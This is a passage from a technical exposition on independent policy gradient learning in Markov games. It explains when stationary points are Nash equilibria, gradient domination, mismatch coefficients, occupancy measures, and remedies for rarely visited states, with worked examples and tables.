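d(s) · maxₐ Āᵢ(s, a) ≤ 0.

In a state with positive visitation, this means no action has a positive averaged advantage, which is the one-step condition. In a state with zero visitation, the inequality holds whatever the agent does.

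When every state is visited, a stationary point satisfies the one-step condition in every state, so no agent can gain by deviating and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is also Markov perfect, because the one-step condition does not depend on the starting state. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point, so the theorem follows.

The performance difference lemma explains why a first-order test can rule out profitable deviations of any size. It gives the actual gain from switching to πᵢ′ as the rate above, with the current visitation d replaced by d′, the visitation after the switch. The advantages are the same in both expressions. If a deviation is profitable, some action must therefore have a positive advantage in some state. When every state is visited, that state also has positive weight in the gradient, so a small move towards that action is profitable too.

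### Why a convex return does not trap the agent

The theorem does not imply that the return rises along the straight line to every better policy. Consider a variation on the two doors, with a single agent and two rooms. In the first room, the agent can pay a toll of 0.1 to enter the second, where it can open a box containing a prize of 1. The game ends once the agent refuses the toll or has had its chance at the box. Play starts in the first room with probability 0.99 and in the second with probability 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent pays the toll with probability x and opens the box with probability y, its return is

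J = 0.99x(0.9y − 0.1) + 0.01y.

An agent that does neither earns 0, and one that always does both earns 0.802. If the agent moves in a straight line from the first policy to the second, so that x = y = t, its return is 0.891t² − 0.089t, which falls at first. The learner got stuck in the same way with the quadratic (x − ¼)².

This agent can escape by raising y alone. The slope in y is only 0.01, but it is positive, so gradient ascent slowly raises the agent's probability of opening the box. Once y exceeds 1/9, the prize is worth the toll, so the slope in x turns positive and both probabilities climb to 1.

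The example relies on two of the assumptions. The agent must be able to change its behaviour in the second room without changing it in the first, and play must sometimes reach the second room even when the agent refuses the toll. If play never started there, the slope in y would be zero at x = 0.

When a deviation changes behaviour in only one state, the first-order test correctly determines whether it improves the return. The actual gain and the first-order rate have the same sign because each is the same weighted advantage multiplied by a positive visitation. The return can therefore initially fall as a player moves towards a better policy only if that policy differs from the current one in at least two states.

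### Gradient domination

In practice, a learner stops near a stationary point, not exactly at one. A bound known as gradient domination covers this case. For any deviation πᵢ′ of agent i, let the mismatch coefficient M be the largest ratio d′(s)/d(s) over all states, where d′ is again the visitation after the deviation. Then

Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ M · (best first-order gain of agent i at π).

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which gives the left-hand side as

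1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σ πᵢ′(aᵢ | s) Āᵢ(s, aᵢ).

Replacing the inner sum in each state with the largest advantage there cannot lower the total. We can then write d′(s) as d(s) times the ratio d′(s)/d(s) and replace each ratio with M. This cannot lower the total either, because the largest advantages are non-negative. The result is M times the best first-order gain. Coverage ensures that no ratio has a zero denominator.

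At x = y = 0 in the toll example, the best first-order gain is 0.01, from opening the box. Switching to the better policy raises the visitation of the second room from 0.001 to 0.0901, so M = 90.1 and the bound is 0.901. The actual gain is 0.802. The difference of 0.099 is the expected toll, which is missing from the bound because the bound replaces the negative advantage in the first room with zero. In the shared-resource game, the bound is exact for a player who switches from fifty-fifty play to permanent cooperation. The best first-order gain is 0.208 × ½ = 0.104, M is 0.775/0.55 = 1.409, and their product is the actual gain of 0.147.

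If no agent's best first-order gain exceeds ε, then no agent can gain more than Mε by deviating, where M is now the largest mismatch coefficient that can arise. The profile is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, and Barakat includes this approximate version in the theorem. M measures how much more often play may visit a state after a deviation than before, and it can be very large when a state is hard to reach.

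Agarwal and colleagues prove a more flexible version for one agent, in which the gradient is taken under one initial distribution, μ, and the gain is measured under another, ρ. The ratio then compares how often the deviating policy visits each state when starting from ρ with how often the current policy does when starting from μ. So an agent can train from an initial distribution that covers all states and still have a guarantee for ρ.

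### The limit of a convergent run

The theorem is about stationary points, and gradient play may never reach one. If it does converge, its limit is a stationary point, provided the step sizes do not shrink towards zero.

The proof uses a property of projections. If p is the point of a convex set closest to z, then (q − p) · (z − p) ≤ 0 for every q in the set. Applying this to one update of gradient play and dividing by the step size η gives, for every permitted policy πᵢ′,

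(πᵢ′ − πᵢ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) · ∇ᵢJᵢ(π⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ (1/η) (πᵢ′ − πᵢ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) · (πᵢ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − πᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾).

If the policies converge to a limit π*, the difference between successive policies on the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and so does the whole right-hand side if η stays above some positive minimum. Because the gradient is a continuous function of the policies, the left-hand side converges to (πᵢ′ − πᵢ*) · ∇ᵢJᵢ(π*). This limit is therefore at most zero for every πᵢ′, so π* is stationary. With coverage, π* is also a Nash equilibrium.

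The agents may use different step sizes, as long as each has a positive minimum. If an agent instead halves its step size every round, its policy can move only a limited distance in total, so it may stop where moving further would still raise the agent's return.

### The stationary points of the shared-resource game

Player 1's return in the shared-resource game is (1 − p₁ + 3p₂)/(1 − 0.9p₁p₂). Its derivative with respect to p₁ is

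∂J₁/∂p₁ = (2.7p₂² + 0.9p₂ − 1) / (1 − 0.9p₁p₂)².

The policy gradient formula gives the same result by multiplying the expected discounted number of rounds in G, which is 1/(1 − 0.9p₁p₂), by the difference between the averaged Q-values of cooperating and defecting.

The numerator is the expression that settled player 1's best reply in the one-step check, and it gives the slope its sign. The slope is therefore positive for every p₁ if p₂ is above 0.464, negative for every p₁ if p₂ is below it, and zero at 0.464. The gradient always points towards the best reply, so a player rests only where it already plays one. The same holds for player 2, which makes the stationary points exactly the three Nash equilibria:

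| Stationary point | Slope of each player's return | Value of G to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | −1 | 1 |
| Both cooperate with probability 0.464 | 0 | 2.39 |
| Both always cooperate | 260 | 30 |

At the two deterministic equilibria the slopes are not zero, but they point out of the permitted range.

The game also shows that the theorem implies little about the quality of a stationary point. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both stationary points, although each player earns 1 under defection and 30 under cooperation.

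### From one agent to general-sum games

The argument comes from the single-agent setting. Agarwal and colleagues trace it to Kakade and Langford's 2002 analysis of conservative policy iteration, and the general idea of gradient domination to Polyak's 1963 paper on optimisation. They use the argument to prove that gradient ascent on the action probabilities finds an optimal policy even though the return is not concave.

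Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove the bound for each player in a two-player zero-sum game and conclude that all stationary points are Nash equilibria. Their players choose a uniformly random action with a small probability to limit the variance of gradient estimates from sampled play. This exploration adds an error term to the bound, proportional to that probability.

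Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, study games with a potential, a single function that changes by an agent's gain or loss whenever that agent alone changes its policy. They apply the bound to the potential, one agent at a time, and show that an approximate stationary point of the potential is an approximate Nash equilibrium. They measure first-order gains over joint policy changes of length at most 1, which adds a factor of the square root of the number of states.

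*Gradient play in stochastic games* and Giannou and colleagues extend the result to general-sum games with any number of agents. The same argument works because the proof doesn't require comparing one agent's rewards with another's. It only uses the fact that each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process while the others' policies are fixed. Giannou and colleagues use random stopping instead of discounting, with a stopping probability that can depend on the state and the joint action. The expected number of visits to a state before the game stops then replaces d(s)/(1 − γ).

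The multi-agent bound looks almost the same as the single-agent one but is much weaker. The single-agent bound covers a switch to any policy, so every stationary point is globally optimal. The multi-agent bound covers only switches by one agent while the others keep their policies fixed, so a stationary point can be bad for everyone if improving on it requires several agents to change policies together.

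A one-shot game in which two agents share every reward illustrates the difference. Both receive 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices could shift a small probability ε from (B, B) to (A, A), raising its expected reward by ε. Two independent agents cannot do this. If each shifts probability ε from B to A, they both choose A with probability only ε², and their choices differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Their expected reward becomes 1 − 2ε + 3ε², which is below 1 for small ε. (B, B) is therefore stationary for the independent agents, and it is a Nash equilibrium, but it yields half the best reward.

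The bound is also less useful for proving convergence in a game. A single agent that takes small enough gradient steps keeps raising its return until it is close to a stationary point, where gradient domination makes its policy close to optimal. But in a game, one agent's step can lower another's return. Daskalakis and colleagues knew of no general optimisation result that could turn the two-player bound into a convergence guarantee, so they had to develop a new proof for the learning rule they studied.

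### Returns are linear in the occupancy measure

There is a second way to see why a non-concave return has no bad stationary points. Instead of describing agent i's behaviour by its action probabilities, describe it by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time in which the state is s and the agent takes aᵢ:

λᵢ(s, aᵢ) = d(s) πᵢ(aᵢ | s).

When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i's return is

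Jᵢ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ λᵢ(s, aᵢ) r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ),

where the sum runs over states and actions, and r̄ᵢ is agent i's reward averaged over the others' actions. This is linear in λᵢ.

The occupancy measures that agent i can achieve also form a convex set. They are the non-negative numbers that satisfy one balance equation for each state s′:

Σ λᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) λᵢ(s, aᵢ).

The sum on the left runs over agent i's actions in s′, and the one on the right runs over all states s and actions aᵢ. P̄ᵢ is the transition probability averaged over the others' actions. The left-hand side is the share of time spent in s′, and the right-hand side adds the contributions from starting in s′ and from arriving there from the previous step. Finding a best reply therefore means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which is a linear programme. Because these constraints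 define a convex set, every stationary point of this problem is a global maximum.

Applying this to gradient play requires translating between the policy and λᵢ. With coverage, dividing λᵢ(s, aᵢ) by d(s) recovers the policy. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) uses the fact that this translation is continuous in both directions. Optimisation researchers say that such a problem has hidden convexity, meaning that it looks difficult in one set of variables but is well behaved in another.

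The shared-resource game makes the hidden structure visible. Suppose player 2 always cooperates, so that player 1's return is convex in p₁. If λ is the share of time in which player 1 cooperates in G, the balance equation gives a share of 0.1 − 0.1λ for defecting there, and the return becomes

10 × (3λ + 4(0.1 − 0.1λ)) = 4 + 26λ.

Player 1's return is linear in λ, rising from 4 to 30. It is curved in p₁ only because λ is not proportional to p₁. At p₁ = ½, the share λ is 0.09, so player 1 is only 9% of the way to full cooperation and its return is about 6.4.

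A straight line between two occupancy measures corresponds to a curved path between two policies. Let agent i move along the path from πᵢ to πᵢ′ that mixes their occupancy measures in the proportions 1 − κ and κ. Its return is then exactly Jᵢ(π) plus κ times the total gain, so the slope at the start of the path equals the total gain. Differentiating the policy along this path shows that, at κ = 0, the probabilities in state s change at the rate

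(d′(s)/d(s)) · (πᵢ′(aᵢ | s) − πᵢ(aᵢ | s)).

The path starts in a permitted direction, up to a scaling factor in each state. At a stationary point, no permitted direction raises the return, so the total gain cannot be positive. The ratios that define the mismatch coefficient are the speeds at which the agent must change its behaviour in each state to follow the path.

In the toll example, the path starts by raising the probability of opening the box 90.1 times as fast as the probability of paying the toll. The initial slope of the return along this path is 90.1 × 0.01 − 0.099 = 0.802, which equals the total gain. The straight line between the two policies raises both probabilities at the same rate, so the return along it falls at first.

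### Utilities that are not sums of rewards

The occupancy argument should extend from linear to concave utilities, because a concave function on a convex set also has no suboptimal stationary points. Barakat and colleagues prove that the theorem holds when each agent's utility is a concave function of the occupancy measure.

Such utilities describe goals that a reward per step cannot express. For example, an agent may want to spread its time as evenly as possible over all states in order to explore them, to match the behaviour of an expert, or to help a team cover an area in set proportions. Gemp and colleagues introduced convex Markov games in 2025, in which each agent's utility is concave in its own occupancy measure. Barakat and colleagues study a larger class, general-utility Markov games, in which agent i's utility may also depend on where the other agents spend their time:

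uᵢ(π) = Fᵢ(λ₁, …, λₙ, π₋ᵢ).

They assume that Fᵢ is differentiable and jointly concave in all the occupancy measures, and that the coverage condition holds.

The one-step condition is not available here, because a utility of this kind has no Bellman equation. The value of an action in one state may depend on how the agent spends its time everywhere else. The proof therefore reduces the problem to one with ordinary rewards:

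1. A concave function lies on or below its tangents. So if a deviation by agent i changes the occupancy measures from λ to λ′, the utility rises by at most ∇Fᵢ(λ) · (λ′ − λ).
2. Treat the entries of ∇Fᵢ(λ) as fixed rewards for being in a state and taking an action. Barakat and colleagues call them pseudo-rewards. The bound from step 1 is now the change in an ordinary discounted return, up to a constant factor.
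3. With the other agents' policies fixed, this return belongs to an ordinary Markov decision process for agent i. Gradient domination for a single agent bounds its change by a mismatch coefficient times the best first-order gain.
4. By the chain rule, the gradient of the return with the pseudo-rewards held fixed equals the gradient of agent i's actual utility. The best first-order gain in step 3 is therefore that of the utility itself.

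Agent i can affect which states everyone visits, so there are pseudo-rewards for the other agents' occupancy measures as well as for agent i's own. Adding up these pseudo-rewards, averaged over the other agents' actions, gives agent i a single reward function.

The result is the same kind of bound as for ordinary games, so a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a stationary point. The pseudo-rewards are the rewards themselves in the linear case, but in the general case they change with the policies and may depend on the other agents' occupancy measures. If they do, the agents have to exchange estimates of these measures to compute their gradients, so their learning is no longer fully independent. An agent whose utility depends only on its own occupancy measure does not need this exchange.

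The argument requires concavity. Suppose a single agent can move freely between two rooms, starts in either with probability ½, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If its utility is (d₁ − ¼)², where d₁ is the share of time in room 1, it can get stuck at a poor stationary point, as with the earlier quadratic. An agent that always chooses room 2 has d₁ = 0.05 and a utility of 0.04. Any small change to its policy raises d₁ or leaves it unchanged, and a slightly higher d₁ lowers the utility. The agent is therefore at a stationary point, although always choosing room 1 would give it d₁ = 0.95 and a utility of 0.49. Barakat and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to some utilities that are not jointly concave, such as the product of two agents' occupancy measures.

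A second difference is that in ordinary games with coverage, an equilibrium from one initial distribution is an equilibrium from every state, but with concave utilities this can fail. Suppose the agent with two rooms wants to divide its time equally between them, so that its utility is −(d₁ − ½)². If it starts in room 1, its probability of leaving room 1 must exceed its probability of leaving room 2 by 1/9, and if it starts in room 2, the probability of leaving room 2 must be higher by the same amount. No time-independent policy is best from both rooms, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium only from the given initial distribution.

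The equivalence also gives a short proof that equilibria exist. One round of gradient play with a fixed step size maps each policy profile to a policy profile. If the gradients are continuous, so is this map. Since the set of all profiles is closed, bounded and convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then implies that the map leaves at least one profile unchanged. That profile is stationary and, by the equivalence, a Nash equilibrium.

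For ordinary games, this is an alternative to Fink's proof, which applies Kakutani's theorem to the map from each profile to its set of best replies. Kakutani's theorem requires these sets to be convex. With concave utilities, the best replies form a convex set when written as occupancy measures, but not necessarily when written as policies. Gemp and colleagues had therefore used a more general theorem by Debreu. The gradient map avoids the problem because it sends each profile to a single profile.

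Because of the continuity requirement, the proof does not directly cover a standard exploration goal, the entropy that measures how evenly an agent spreads its time. This entropy has an infinite slope wherever the agent gives an action zero probability. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm makes the slope finite and keeps the utility concave.

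## States that are rarely or never visited

Without the coverage condition, a stationary point need not be a Nash equilibrium. If play never reaches a state, every derivative for that state is zero, so gradient updates will not change an agent's policy there, even if it is bad.

The entry game shows what can go wrong. Play starts in state s₀, where the choices are "exit", which pays 1 and ends play, and "enter", which pays nothing and leads to state s₁. In s₁ the choices are "good", which pays 3, and "bad", which pays 0, and play ends after either. The discount factor is 0.9. If x is the probability of entering and y the probability of choosing good, the return is

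J = 1 − x + 2.7xy.

### A trap for one agent, an equilibrium for two

Suppose a single agent chooses in both states. It always exits, and it would choose bad if it reached s₁, so x = y = 0 and its return is 1. The slope of the return in x is 2.7y − 1 = −1, so entering more often lowers the return. The slope in y is 2.7x = 0, because the agent never reaches s₁. The policy is therefore stationary. But entering and then choosing good would return 2.7, which is 1.7 more. With one agent, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, so this stationary policy is not a Nash equilibrium.

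Every policy with x = 0 and y at most 1/2.7, or about 0.370, is stationary. In the limit of small steps, gradient ascent keeps x² − (y − 0.370)² constant until the policy reaches the edge of the permitted range, so a learner that starts with x + y below 0.370 stops at x = 0. These starting points make up about 7% of all policies.

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether gradient ascent with the softmax parameterisation can fail in this way when the starting distribution leaves out a state. Under this parameterisation, action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of unconstrained parameters. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that gradient ascent can fail in this setting. For some decision process and some starting distribution of this kind, a suboptimal stationary point attracts gradient ascent from all sufficiently close policies.

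If a second agent makes the choice in s₁ and both agents get the same payoff, the return J and its slopes are unchanged, so "exit, bad" is still stationary. It is now also a Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and agent 2's payoff would not change if it switched to good, because play never reaches s₁. The profile is not Markov perfect, since agent 2 would gain 3 by switching if play started in s₁.

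The performance difference lemma explains why the two versions differ. At a stationary point, an agent can have an action with a positive averaged advantage only in a state that play never visits. That advantage adds to the gain from a deviation only if the deviation leads play to that state. So a stationary point can fail to be a Nash equilibrium only if some agent can lead play into an unvisited state by itself and has a better action there. The single agent meets both conditions. With two agents, agent 1 can lead play to s₁ but has no choice there, and agent 2 has a choice there but cannot lead play to it.

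### Starting in s₁ one time in a hundred

Suppose play now starts in s₁ with probability 0.01 and in s₀ otherwise. Every state has positive visitation, so the equivalence theorem applies, and the return is

J = 0.99(1 − x + 2.7xy) + 0.03y.

At "exit, bad" the slope in y is now 0.03 instead of zero, so the policy is no longer stationary. The slope in x is −0.99, so the best first-order gain is 0.03. For a single agent, the true gain from switching to "enter, good" is 2.703 − 0.99 = 1.713, 57 times as much.

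The mismatch coefficient accounts for this difference. As in the toll example, the switch raises the visitation of the second state by a factor of 90.1, from 0.001 to 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.0901. Gradient domination therefore bounds the gain by 90.1 × 0.03 = 2.703, which exceeds the true gain by 0.99, the expected exit payment.

The bound holds with equality at another policy, where the agent always exits but would choose good in s₁ with probability 0.370, which makes entering and exiting equally attractive. The best first-order gain is then 0.0189 and the true gain is 1.702, or 90.1 times as much, so no smaller constant would work for every policy in this game.

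With two agents, the slope is just as small, but so is the gain from deviating alone. Agent 2 cannot affect how often play reaches s₁, so its mismatch coefficient is 1, and it would gain only 0.03 by switching to good. Neither agent can gain more than that alone, although the two together could gain 1.713.

### Nearly stationary means nearly Nash

These calculations are instances of the approximate version of the equivalence theorem. If every agent's best first-order gain is at most ε, then no agent's true gain can exceed Mε, where M is the largest mismatch coefficient in the game.

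Barakat and colleagues use a slightly smaller constant. An agent may have several best replies to the others' policies, and the bound needs to hold for only one of them, so they choose the one with the smallest mismatch and then take the worst case over all agents and profiles. The constant therefore depends only on how well current play covers the states that a best reply would visit.

A simple upper limit on M follows from the starting distribution. The visitation of a state is never below (1 − γ) times its starting probability and never above 1, so

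M ≤ 1 / ((1 − γ) · smallest starting probability).

In the entry game this gives 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000, much larger than 90.1. When the starting state is drawn uniformly from S states, the limit is S/(1 − γ), which is 200 for 20 states and a discount factor of 0.9.

A large M makes it hard to know when to stop learning. If M is 90.1, an agent's first-order gain must be below about 0.0001 to guarantee that it is within 0.01 of a best reply. A large M can also slow learning. For one agent with exact gradients, Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rounds projected gradient ascent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The bound grows with the square of a mismatch coefficient, so a coefficient ten times as large raises it a hundredfold.

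### How large the coefficient can be

The coefficient can grow exponentially with the number of steps between the start and the reward. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a chain of H + 2 states and a discount factor of H/(H + 1). The agent starts at one end, and the only reward is at the other. In each state, only one of the agent's four actions leads towards the reward.

Suppose the agent chooses the forward action with probability below ¼ in every state. This starting point is not contrived, because any policy must give some action a probability of at most ¼, and in some chains that action is the forward one. Even with a probability of exactly ¼, the chance of ten forward moves in a row is about one in a million. Agarwal and colleagues put the mismatch coefficient for such policies on the order of 4ᴴ or more.

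They prove that the gradient at these policies has length at most (1/3)^(H/4) once the chain is long enough, while the agent's return is below the optimum by about (H + 1)/8 or more. For H = 600, the gradient is shorter than 10⁻⁷¹ and the return is at least 75 below the optimum. The agent chooses every action with positive probability, so it visits every state and the policy is not exactly stationary, but for practical purposes it can be treated as stationary. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help either.

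Learning from sampled play is no easier. An agent that explores at random will almost never reach the reward, and its gradient estimate is zero until it does. The chain is hard for policy gradients in particular. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore, such as R-MAX, solve it with polynomially many samples.

### Restarts, random actions and other remedies

One remedy is to give every state a positive probability of being the starting state in training, so that coverage holds and every stationary point is Markov perfect. This removes equilibria such as "exit, bad" and adds none. It also reduces the mismatch coefficient. If half of all training runs of the entry game start in s₁ and performance is still measured from s₀, the coefficient is 2. If only 1% start in s₁, it is 90.

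The best starting distribution is hard to know in advance. According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), starting from the long-run state distribution of an optimal policy gives one version of the coefficient its lowest possible value, 1. But an agent that knew this distribution would already know a good deal about the optimal policy. In a game, the distribution would also have to suit the best replies to every profile the agents might pass through while learning. A uniform distribution requires none of this knowledge, but the upper bound it gives on the coefficient grows with the number of states.

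Restarts also require control over the environment. For problems with a fixed number of periods, *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a result that requires the agent to sometimes start with only a few periods left. This is usually possible in a simulator but much less practical for a robot in a building or a firm in a market. In a game, all the agents also have to restart together.

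Forced exploration does not require such control. Each agent follows its policy with probability 1 − α and picks an action uniformly at random with probability α. In the entry game, the agent then enters at least α/2 of the time, which gives y a positive slope. But the agents keep exploring after they have learned, so the final profile is only approximately an equilibrium of the original game.

The next table compares the remedies in the entry game. The parameters are x and y, and each learner starts as close to "exit, bad" as its constraints allow and uses exact gradients with a step size of 0.1. The middle column gives the number of rounds until y passes 0.370, after which entering has a higher payoff than exiting and x starts to rise. The results are the same for one agent and for two agents with a common payoff.

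| Remedy | Rounds until entering pays | Final loss from s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 1.7 |
| Start in s₁ with probability 0.01 | 124 | 0 |
| Start in s₁ with probability 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Random action with probability 0.01 | 271 | 0.02 |
| Random action with probability 0.1 | 24 | 0.21 |
| Update without the visitation factor | 2 | 0 |

Forced exploration becomes much weaker when a state is several steps away, because the chance of reaching it by accident is a product of small probabilities. For a single agent, *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) assumes that some deterministic optimal policy keeps visiting every state, and proves that any policy that gives every action a positive probability then also keeps visiting every state. But the guaranteed speed at which play spreads over the states shrinks as a power of the smallest action probability.

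The problem is worse with several agents. Suppose play reaches a state only if each of five agents chooses a particular one of its two actions, and each agent takes that action only when it acts at random. With α = 0.1, each agent takes it 5% of the time, so all five do so together about once in three million rounds.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* uses random actions for another purpose, to let each agent estimate the averaged Q-value of every action from sampled play. The paper separately assumes that play can reach every state within a fixed number of steps under any policy. A larger probability of random action, α, moves the result further from an equilibrium, while a smaller one requires more samples. The analysis, which covers games with a potential, sets α to (1 − γ)ε/(6M) for a target error of ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, a target error of 0.1 and M = 90.1, about one action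 in 54,000 is random. The bound on the total number of samples grows with the sixth power of M.

The last row of the table is a change to the learning rule. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) observe that ordinary gradient play can be slow in rarely visited states because each state's gradient is proportional to its visitation. They remove that factor, so each agent moves its policy in every state along its averaged Q-values. In the entry game, the slope for y becomes 3 however rarely play reaches s₁. A profile that this rule leaves unchanged satisfies the one-step condition in every state, so it is Markov perfect.

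This rule requires Q-values for states the players may never visit. An agent with a model of the game can compute these values, but an agent learning from experience must visit those states first. For sampled play, Ding and colleagues reintroduce random actions, and their error bound includes a mismatch coefficient.

For a single agent with exact gradients, Agarwal and colleagues prove a convergence bound for a related method, the natural policy gradient, that does not depend on the coefficient. The method rescales the gradient to cancel the effect of visitation, and comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 rounds, however many states there are.

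Exploration can also be a separate stage of training. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a strategy that explores first and then improves the policy. The exploration guarantees a minimum visitation for all states outside an exceptional set. The paper does not derive a bound on the mismatch coefficient from this guarantee, but the coefficient was usually moderate in its experiments. The paper also warns that exploration can be wasteful, as in the "noisy TV" problem, where a novelty-seeking agent keeps watching a screen of random images.

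### Poor equilibria in a coordination game

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) studies a game, taken from earlier work by Craig Boutilier, in which a state that play never reaches supports a set of poor equilibria. The two agents always receive the same payoff. In the first state, agent 1 alone chooses between a safe branch, which pays 5 whatever the agents do next, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents choose a or b at the same time, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ.

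Let p be the probability that agent 1 takes the risky branch, and let q and r be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose a there. Both branches have the same length, so discounting scales all the payoffs equally and can be left out. The expected payoff is

5 + p(10(2q − 1)(2r − 1) − 5).

In the best equilibria, agent 1 takes the risky branch, the agents both choose a or both choose b, and the payoff is 10. In the poor equilibria, agent 1 always takes the safe branch, r is between ¼ and ¾, q can take any value, and the payoff is 5. Agent 1 has no reason to switch, because it could earn at most 10|2r − 1| on the risky branch, which is no more than 5 for these values of r. Agent 2 has no reason to prefer a or b, because its choice doesn't affect the payoff when agent 1 takes the safe branch.

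The set of stationary points is larger still. When p = 0, the slopes in q and r are zero, and the slope in p is at most zero whenever (2q − 1)(2r − 1) ≤ ½. About 92% of all pairs (q, r) satisfy this condition, but only half of all pairs give equilibria. For example, suppose agent 1 takes the safe branch and would choose b on the risky one, while agent 2 would choose a. This profile is stationary, but agent 1 could raise the payoff from 5 to 10 by taking the risky branch and choosing a. To do so, it must change its behaviour in two states at once, like the single agent in the entry game.

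If training sometimes started on the risky branch, only one of the poor equilibria would remain, the one with q = r = ½. It is Markov perfect, so coverage cannot rule it out. Against an opponent that plays each action with probability ½, both actions are equally good, and the risky branch is worth 0. But if both agents favour the same action even slightly, each agent's gradient strengthens that preference, and they move away from this equilibrium.

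Peshkin and colleagues ran independent gradient learning on the original game, without such restarts. The agents estimated their gradients from sampled play, with a learning rate of 0.003 and a discount factor of 0.99. In a typical run, they first moved towards a poor equilibrium, with agent 1 favouring the safe branch and agent 2 choosing almost at random. The payoff later rose again, and its average over 10 runs ended very close to 10.

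Peshkin and colleagues attribute the escape to their agents' softmax parameterisation. Under softmax, p can approach 0 but never reach it, so play still occasionally enters the risky branch. Agent 2 therefore always has a small incentive to commit to one action, and once it does, the risky branch becomes worth taking.

Learners that set their probabilities directly can also get stuck in this game. If they start at p = ½ and q = r = 0.55 and follow exact gradients in small steps, the slope in p is initially −4.9, while the slopes in q and r are only 1. By the time p reaches 0, q and r have risen to only about 0.65, and learning stops at a payoff of 5.

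## Restricted policy classes: softmax, function approximation and partial observation

The equivalence theorem covers agents that set their action probabilities directly and separately in every state. Many learning agents instead compute the probabilities from other parameters, share parameters across states, or cannot tell some states apart. Each of these differences can create stationary points that are not Nash equilibria, even when play visits every state.

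### Rest points under softmax

Under the softmax parameterisation, agent i has one unconstrained parameter θ(s, a) for each state and action, and its policy is

πᵢ(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, b),

where the sum runs over the agent's actions b. Any real parameters give valid probabilities, so gradient play needs no projection. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, describe softmax as perhaps the most popular parameterisation in practice.

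A small increase in θ(s, a) raises the probability of a at the rate πᵢ(a | s)(1 − πᵢ(a | s)) and lowers that of every other action b at the rate πᵢ(a | s)πᵢ(b | s). Multiplying each rate by the return's derivative with respect to that probability, d(s)Q̄ᵢ/(1 − γ), and adding up gives

∂Jᵢ / ∂θ(s, a) = d(s) πᵢ(a | s) Āᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The new factor, the probability of the action itself, is always positive at finite parameters. With coverage, the gradient is therefore zero only if every averaged advantage is zero, so that every agent is indifferent between all its actions in every state. The stationary points at finite parameters are exactly the equilibria in which every agent plays every action with positive probability.

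Under softmax, a policy becomes deterministic only in the limit of infinite parameters. As a learner approaches a deterministic policy, its gradient shrinks to zero whether or not the policy is good. The unused actions have probabilities near zero, and the action in use has an advantage near zero because the probability-weighted advantages in each state sum to zero. Every deterministic profile is therefore a stationary point in the limit. Two agents with two actions in each of 20 states have 2⁴⁰ such profiles, about a trillion.

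Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is one of these rest points. In a single round of the shared-resource game, a player always gains 1 by defecting. If the player adjusts its probability of cooperating, p, directly, the slope of its payoff in p is −1 everywhere. If it instead learns a number x, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the slope in x is −p(1 − p), which is −0.0099 at p = 0.99 and approaches 0 as p approaches 1.

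The table gives the approximate number of rounds until p falls to ½, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1. The last column gives the number when the log barrier, a small penalty on rare actions discussed below, is added.

| Starting value of p | Direct | Softmax | Softmax with log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 1,100 | 770 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 10,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.999999 | 5 | 10 million | 9,300 |

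### Whether softmax learning can end at a non-equilibrium

The softmax player in the prisoner's dilemma leaves cooperation, though slowly. More generally, in any game with coverage and two actions per agent in each state, the limit is a Nash equilibrium whatever the rewards, as long as the agents' policies converge and the step sizes stay fixed. If action a has a higher averaged Q-value than action b at the limit, it also has a higher one in all late rounds, because averaged Q-values change continuously with the policies. By the gradient formula, every late update then raises the parameter of a and lowers that of b, so the odds of a keep rising. The odds cannot settle at a finite value, because the updates would then not shrink to zero. The probability of a therefore converges to 1, and the limit satisfies the one-step condition in every state, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

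With three actions, the odds can temporarily shift away from the best action. Suppose an agent almost always plays b, while a is better than b and c is worse. Action c lowers the average, which gives b a positive advantage. If πᵢ(c | s)|Āᵢ(s, c)| is more than twice πᵢ(a | s)Āᵢ(s, a), the parameter of b rises faster than that of a, so the odds of a relative to b fall.

*Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) adapts a single-agent proof by Agarwal and colleagues to games with a potential and any number of actions. It proves that if all agents' parameters converge, the limiting policies form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the gradient formula when the limits are finite, so the theorem matters when parameters grow without bound.

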